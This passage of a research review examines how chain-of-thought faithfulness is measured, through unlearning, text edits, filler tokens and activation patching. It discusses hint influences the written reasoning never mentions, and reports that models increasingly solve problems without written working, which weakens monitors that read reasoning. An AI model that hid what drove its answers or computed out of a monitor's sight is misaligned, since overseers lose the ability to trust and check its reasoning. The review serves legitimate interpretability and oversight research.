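The control figures can be this high even though the procedure mostly kept specificity above 95%, because the hard score gives accidental flips many chances to count. If forgetting each sentence has a 5% chance of flipping an unrelated answer, and the reasoning has seven sentences, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also count a flip after any of the five training passes, which raises the chance further. Longer reasoning should then score higher regardless of its content, and they found that both the original and control scores rose with the number of steps.

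For Llama-3-8B, a 14-percentage-point gap remains between the original and irrelevant sentences, which is decent evidence that the content of some steps matters. Subtracting the control is only a rough correction, because a question whose answer flips by accident might also depend on the real step. The tiny gap at 70 billion parameters doesn't show that larger models write less faithful reasoning, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues reused the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rates, and they suggest that a larger model may have more alternative routes to an answer. The raw hard score can't serve as a lower bound when so many answers change for unrelated reasons.

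### What the test leaves out

Even with perfectly precise unlearning, the test would cover only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. This excludes the cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer, which is where it most clearly mattered. For the remaining questions, Tutek and colleagues assume that two runs with the same answer used the same internal reasoning, but a model choosing among four options could easily reach the same one in two different ways. The test measures whether the direct answer depends on the knowledge in a sentence, so it applies to the run that produced the sentence only if that assumption holds. Patching the steps as a model writes them doesn't require this assumption.

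The training also changes only the second matrix of each MLP layer, which ROME treats as a memory, so the test is subject to the same dispute over whether facts are stored there. If some of the knowledge is stored elsewhere, the model may keep enough of it to give the same answer.

A third gap concerns influences that the written reasoning never mentions. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied the unlearning test to reasoning that had failed this hint test. On every dataset and with every type of hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B texts they could evaluate passed. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than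 unfaithful.

The distinction is sound because a text can omit one influence and describe others correctly. The pass rate supports it less well, because when Mitsuhashi and colleagues made the same model forget irrelevant sentences, on prompts without hints, 45.6% of its answers changed. The results also varied between models. Gemma-3-4B did worse on the unlearning test but better on a test that replaces the whole reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues point out that unlearning can test only the knowledge that the text states, so a model could pass while leaving out the influence that a reader most needed to know about.

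### Steps that people find convincing

Tutek and colleagues also asked whether people can tell which steps matter. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its reasoning, and rated from 1 to 5 how well one highlighted sentence supported the answer. Over a sample of 100, the correlation between these ratings and the soft scores was 0.15.

Tutek and colleagues take this as further evidence that faithfulness and plausibility are different properties. That is believable, since the participants were only judging an argument. But the soft score also includes the accidental effects of unlearning, which would weaken the correlation even if people were excellent judges. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.15 is also hard to distinguish from zero. The result is a reason not to trust a step just because it sounds convincing, but it doesn't show that the soft score identifies the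 right steps.

### Training for one kind of faithfulness

If text editing and unlearning measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). They sampled 40 reasoning texts per question, scored them with one faithfulness metric, and picked the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best text or to prefer it to the worst, and scored the trained model with all six metrics.

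Four of the training targets were contextual: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake into it, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. The fifth was parametric and measured the share of sentences that change the answer when the model forgets them. Unlike the hard score, this share doesn't automatically rise with the length of the text. The sixth metric, used only for evaluation, compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning.

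Training on a contextual target raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. The table gives the average change in that score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training target | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Filler in place of reasoning | +0.040 | +0.026 |
| Reasoning cut short | +0.032 | +0.008 |
| Paraphrased reasoning | +0.021 | +0.018 |
| Inserted mistake | +0.010 | +0.019 |
| Unlearning (parametric) | +0.048 | +0.032 |

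These gains are small. On OpenBookQA, the models' parametric scores started between 0.14 and 0.22, and even training directly on that score added only about five sentences per hundred. There were also exceptions, such as on LogiQA, where five of the eight contextual training runs lowered Gemma3-4B's parametric score.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the transfer is asymmetric and that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target, because training on it raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases. That is 85%, barely above the 83% in the other direction. They also excluded one run, Llama3.1-8B trained by imitation on LogiQA, because its contextual scores were so poor. Adding its five results gives 48 of 60, or 80%. Their better argument is that the size of the gain varies widely between contextual targets, as the table shows.

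The positive link between the two kinds of faithfulness seems better supported than the asymmetry, but its cause is unclear. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, whichever metric the researchers trained on, so some of the shared improvement may come from generally better reasoning. Results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the metrics still respond to different things. Of the 20 texts with the largest parametric gains, at most three were also in the top 20 for any one contextual metric.

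The unlearning test is slow and poorly suited to mathematics and code. It took an average of 20 minutes per question on an A100 processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the reasoning short, and recent reasoning models write far longer texts than the models in these studies. In mathematics and code, the content words are mostly numbers and operators that also appear in many other problems, so training a model to forget them in one reasoning step may damage its arithmetic elsewhere without removing the step.

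## Patching the steps a model writes, 2024 to 2026

Unlearning tests a model's direct answer. Other tests intervene while the model is using the steps it has written, either by changing the words or by keeping them and patching the activations at their positions.

### Cutting, spoiling and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed its written reasoning in four ways:

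- Early answering: cut the text off after a sentence and ask for the answer.
- Adding a mistake: have another model write a wrong version of one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning of the text, then let the model continue.
- Filler: replace the whole text with a row of ellipses.

If cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have computed the answer before writing the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries hidden information, and replacing it with filler tests whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to compute over.

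The table gives results for four of the eight sets. Each dependence score is roughly the chance that the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (cuts) | Dependence (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
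| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model can depend on its written reasoning without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, writing out the reasoning hardly improved accuracy, but the answers depended on that reasoning more than they did in any other question set except algebra.

Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same and filler tokens did not raise it, so this model did not seem to do useful hidden computation on the filler. This has not held for all later models: Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, cite newer work in which filler improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks.

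Whether models need their written steps has since come to matter in practice, because companies often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. When a model can do that much without writing, the fact that it wrote steps is weaker evidence that it needed them, and researchers have more reason to look at its activations.

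### Comparing the answer's map with the explanation's map

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching to compare an answer with the explanation that a model gives for it. They changed a key word in the prompt so that the right answer changed too, for instance by turning blue curtains red. Patching in the clean state at each token and layer in turn gave a map of effects on the original answer. They made a second map for the explanation, averaging over its tokens, and scored the pair by cosine similarity:

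causal faithfulness = (answer map · explanation map) / (length of answer map × length of explanation map)

The score is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so if three states have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer and 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the explanation, the score is still 1.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on three datasets. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than its base version in all nine comparisons. On a task about statements that defy common sense, tuning raised the score from −0.06 to 0.44 in the smallest model and from 0.39 to 0.51 in the largest.

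Similar maps show that the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the prompt, but not that the explanation correctly describes how the model used them. "No, because the curtains are blue" and "No, although the curtains are blue" could have almost the same map. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what kind of parents make the happiest child. The largest base model chose "loving couple", and its muddled explanation about birth and adoption being related to parents scored 0.70. The tuned model chose the same answer, and its explanation that a loving couple provides a supportive environment scored 0.56.

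These models also wrote their explanations after answering, so the explanations could not have influenced the answers. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, and testing whether it does requires patching the reasoning itself.

### Patching in the absence of reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each question with and without reasoning in the prompt. At one layer at a time, they replaced the states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If R is the fall from patching the reasoning and C the fall from the control, then apart from some safeguards against tiny numbers,

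mediation index = (R − C) / (R + C), or 0 if C is larger than R

With R = 0.9 and C = 0.3, the index is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. With R = 2.0 and C = 2.5, the index is 0, even though patching the reasoning cut the answer's probability to about a seventh. An index of 0 therefore means the reasoning tokens mattered no more than other tokens, but they may still have mattered.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index over all layers ranged from 0.123 in a small mixture-of-experts model to 0 in Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that models with a very low index may write fluent reasoning but reach the answer without using it. They add that the index can also be low in later layers because the model has already read the reasoning and moved the information to other tokens.

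A more serious problem is that the models had not written this reasoning. For the yes-or-no questions, the prompt listed facts, sub-questions and evidence taken from the dataset. For questions about common misconceptions, the only "reasoning" was the phrase "Let's think step by step". Scores near zero on those questions show that the phrase did not matter much, which is unsurprising. The copied states were also a poor match, because the prompt without reasoning has different words at the same positions or has already ended. The zero for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores steps it writes itself.

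### Swapping one step for another

Seven months later, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* reported a very different result for Qwen3-4B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used steps the model had written itself and predicted a specific new answer for each patch, as in an interchange intervention.

Their prompts list facts about invented names, so the model cannot know the answers from training. A simple prompt of this kind might contain these facts:

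- The guide of Zorp is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Tavel.
- The rival of Melb is Dosk.

Asked for the rival of Zorp's guide, the model should write "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Tavel", and answer "Tavel". In an altered prompt, Zorp's guide is Melb. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the altered prompt until the model writes "Melb" as its first step, and store the residual stream at those tokens at one layer.
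2. Run the original prompt with the original text up to the end of "Step 1: Grunkum".
3. Overwrite the states at "Grunkum" with the stored states for "Melb", leaving the word itself in place.
4. Let the model write the rest, and check whether it answers "Dosk".

A patch that merely damaged the computation would rarely produce "Dosk", so this test is stricter than one that counts any change or any fall in probability.

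Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made 250 questions that need two to six lookups. They kept the ones each model answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the step patched at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Share giving the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same states in at a random position | 11.3% |
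| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

In another control, the researchers patched in a name from a different question, one that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The model gave that name as its answer only 1% to 15% of the time. So the model usually looks up the patched name in the list and continues from there, rather than outputting the name directly.

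This is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B uses the steps it writes on this task. The model keeps writing after the patch, so the new answer may also depend on the new text. For example, if the model then writes "Step 2: Dosk", the answer can repeat that step.

#### The gap between patching and editing

On the same questions and steps, editing the text gave the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. Only the edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The gap was 20.2 points for questions with two lookups and 6.6 for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is, especially on easy questions.

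The gap is well established, but another possible explanation is that the patch is a weaker intervention. An edit changes the step at every layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where the model can still use it when processing later tokens. The method also drops part of a name when the two names have different numbers of tokens. The result for the underlying fact supports this explanation. The answer depends on that fact by design, yet patching it succeeded only 83% of the time, so a failed patch doesn't always mean that the model ignored what the researchers patched.

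#### The smaller model

In Qwen3-1.7B, patching a step gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases at the best middle layer. The rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, whereas in Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as a sign that the smaller model's written steps become mere narration as the task gets harder.

That may be part of the explanation, but the smaller model could also be failing to work out the new answer. After a patch to an early step, it has to look up several unfamiliar names in a row, and a single mistake counts as a failure. If each lookup succeeded 80% of the time, five in a row would succeed only 33% of the time. The text-editing results also support this explanation. They stayed 9 to 19 points above the patching results, so they must have fallen from at least 77% to at most 49%. So most of the decline occurs even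 when the new step is visible in the text.

### An influence that the text leaves out

A model may use every step it writes and still leave out something that affected its answer. Im and colleagues looked for such an influence inside two models, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether a story's author was in the wrong. In half the runs, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

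The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in the DeepSeek model. A search for phrases such as "the user suggests" found acknowledgements of the suggestion in 4 of Gemma's 500 responses and 113 of the DeepSeek model's. The search may have missed acknowledgements worded differently.

Comparing responses with and without the suggestion is difficult, because a model words its reasoning differently each time. Im and colleagues therefore kept one response fixed and ran it after both prompts. At every token, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, using the KL divergence. They then patched states from one run into the other and calculated

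recovery = 1 − (divergence after the patch / divergence before it)

If patching reduced the average divergence from 0.50 to 0.40, the recovery would be 20%.

To decide which tokens to patch, they trained a small network to edit the residual stream halfway through the model's layers, so that running the model on one prompt gave the probabilities of the other. They then used integrated gradients to estimate the importance of the edit at each token. Many of the important edits were at the closing question ("Is the author in the wrong?") and at tokens with no content, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, the token for a four-space indent was in the top 5% by importance in 29.5% of its appearances.

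The edits came from a separate network, so the researchers checked the result by patching the models' own states. Patching the question and filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the shift in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. Patching random sets of the same number of tokens recovered about one-eighth to one-half as much.

Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. It is much more than chance, but over 80% of the shift remains unexplained. The patch covered only some tokens, and others probably carry much of the rest. The finding about the question tokens is less surprising than the one about filler, since the question directly follows the suggestion and attention heads can easily copy information from one to the other.

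Some of the effects were on wording. In one example, patching the question and filler tokens made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" rather than "choose" whether the author was in the wrong. A reader would hardly notice such a change, and no sentence in the reasoning corresponds to it. However, an influence can still act through the reasoning without being acknowledged there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) cites an analysis by Zaman and Srivastava in which hints that the text never mentioned still affected the answer through the text.

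### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Several studies copy a state from written reasoning into a run where the model has to answer at once, which is the opposite direction from Sathyanarayanan's patching. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this for 1,319 school maths problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They copied the state at a single token of the reasoning over the state at the last token of a prompt that asked for only the final number.

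Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with reasoning. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each problem had so many patches. A typical solution has around 180 tokens, and the researchers patched about half of the 32 layers, which gives nearly 3,000 patches. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, 99.7% of problems would have at least one success.

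Luck is not the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still gave the right answer. The success rates for different kinds of token are more informative:

| Token in the reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb ("eats") | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Person or thing ("ducks") | 36.1% | 39.6% |
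| Result of a calculation (13 in "16 − 3 = 13") | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Number that goes into a calculation (16 or 3) | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that words hold richer information about the solution than numbers do. One would expect the opposite if each intermediate result were stored at the number that states it.

Llama's output after each patch suggests another reading. Patches from numbers mostly made it give a bare number, which was usually wrong. Patches from verbs made it write out a full solution in 30.4% of cases, and over 60% of those solutions were right. Patching in a verb's state might therefore do little more than switch the model from giving a bare answer to working through the problem from scratch. This would also explain how a patch from failed reasoning can lead to the right answer.

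A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks and counts partly against this reading. For each question, they averaged the states that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. In Llama, this raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary written reasoning. Using a single direction averaged over each task left accuracy at 46%, so a general signal to start reasoning was not enough.

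Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to sort the states, though, so these directions are not an independent test. Averaging states known to produce the right answer should give another state that produces it. The experiment shows that such a direction exists for most questions, but not that the model uses it when writing its reasoning.

Dura and colleagues patched attention heads instead of whole states, using 32 word problems and a model with half a billion parameters. They copied each head's output at each token of the reasoning into a run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is". No single head meaningfully moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning, but patching a set of the best heads together did. Heads patched from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The heads therefore seem to carry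 some information that is useful on any problem and some that is specific to one.

They also set the selected heads to zero while the model wrote its reasoning, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%. Accuracy fell to 37.5% when they removed random heads, and to 12.5% when they removed heads chosen by how strongly the output responded to random activations. At 12.5%, the model solved only four more problems than it did without the selected heads. In some runs, the ablated model left out the phrase "The answer is" or mixed the example in the prompt with the problem it had to solve. The selected heads clearly matter for producing an answer, but it is less clear that they matter for the reasoning in particular.

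### Whether text editing overstates or understates faithfulness

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that text editing changed answers more often than patching did, and concluded that text editing overstates faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues had found in 2025 that text editing usually changed fewer answers than unlearning did, and suggested that it may understate faithfulness. The two results are compatible because the tests respond to different things. The table shows the result each test should give in three simple cases if it works perfectly.

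| How the model reaches its answer | Edit the step | Patch the step | Unlearn the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the written step, and the fact is only in the prompt | New answer | New answer | Same answer |
| It recalls the fact from its weights and ignores the written step | Same answer | Same answer | New answer |
| It recalls the fact, writes it down and reads it back | New answer | New answer | New answer |

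The invented names belong in the top row. Tutek and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, so many of their questions belong closer to the middle row.

The studies also counted changes differently. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted a change only if the model gave one particular answer after the intervention. Tutek and colleagues counted any new answer, and they tried unlearning on every sentence but text editing on only one. Some of the difference between editing and unlearning therefore comes from the scoring and from answers that changed by chance. Some of the difference between editing and patching may also come from incomplete patches.

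Neither study applied all three tests to the same questions. Until someone does, it is safer to treat a text-editing score as a measure of contextual faithfulness than as an upper or lower limit on faithfulness in general.

### Why effects do not line up with steps

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could match a patch to a step because they designed the task so that each step was one name of at most three tokens, in a fixed format. In ordinary reasoning, a step is a sentence, and a 20-token sentence in a 36-layer model has 720 residual-stream states. Nothing marks which of them hold the sentence's content. Patching one state may have no effect if the others hold the same information, while patching all of them also replaces the grammar, the tone and any information they hold about the rest of the problem.

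The state at one token can also hold information about several steps. For example, the state at the end of step 3 may include the results of steps 1 and 2, or a plan for step 4. A large effect from patching that state would not show which of these the model used.

A model may not keep separate steps at all. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied this in a small transformer that reasons in six internal vectors instead of words. Its task was to update a number repeatedly:

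new number = (old number × next input + 1), keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With two updates, the researchers could read the intermediate result from all six vectors, but patching restored the right answer only near the start of the sequence. With four or more updates, they could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results. Part of the reason is that multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so the model no longer needs to retain which of them it had. It can therefore get the right answer without holding the full list of steps a person would write.

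Effects can also appear in parts of the text that have no meaning. Im and colleagues found part of the suggestion's influence at indents and line breaks, which a researcher cannot compare with a sentence. A study that patched only the words of each step would have missed this influence.

Matching the tokens of two runs is also difficult, because changing the prompt changes the sentences the model writes and their order. Each of these studies works around the problem, but each workaround has a drawback. A rigid format makes the steps line up but is unlike ordinary reasoning. Keeping one response fixed, as Im and colleagues did, means that under one of the two prompts the model is processing text it might not have written. Copying a state into a direct answer avoids alignment but moves the state to a place where the model would not normally use it.

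Even a well-aligned patch may reveal less about the computation than it seems to. In the lowest layers, as in the rhyming experiment, patching is almost the same as editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose layer 8 for their main result partly for this reason. In higher layers, where a patch would differ more from an edit, the effect faded, and by layer 20 it was gone. At layer 8, the state at "Grunkum" may still mainly represent the name itself. If so, the 76.9% shows that the model reads the name it has written, which is contextual faithfulness measured through internal states. Finding out how the model arrived at the name would require patching the states that come before the step.
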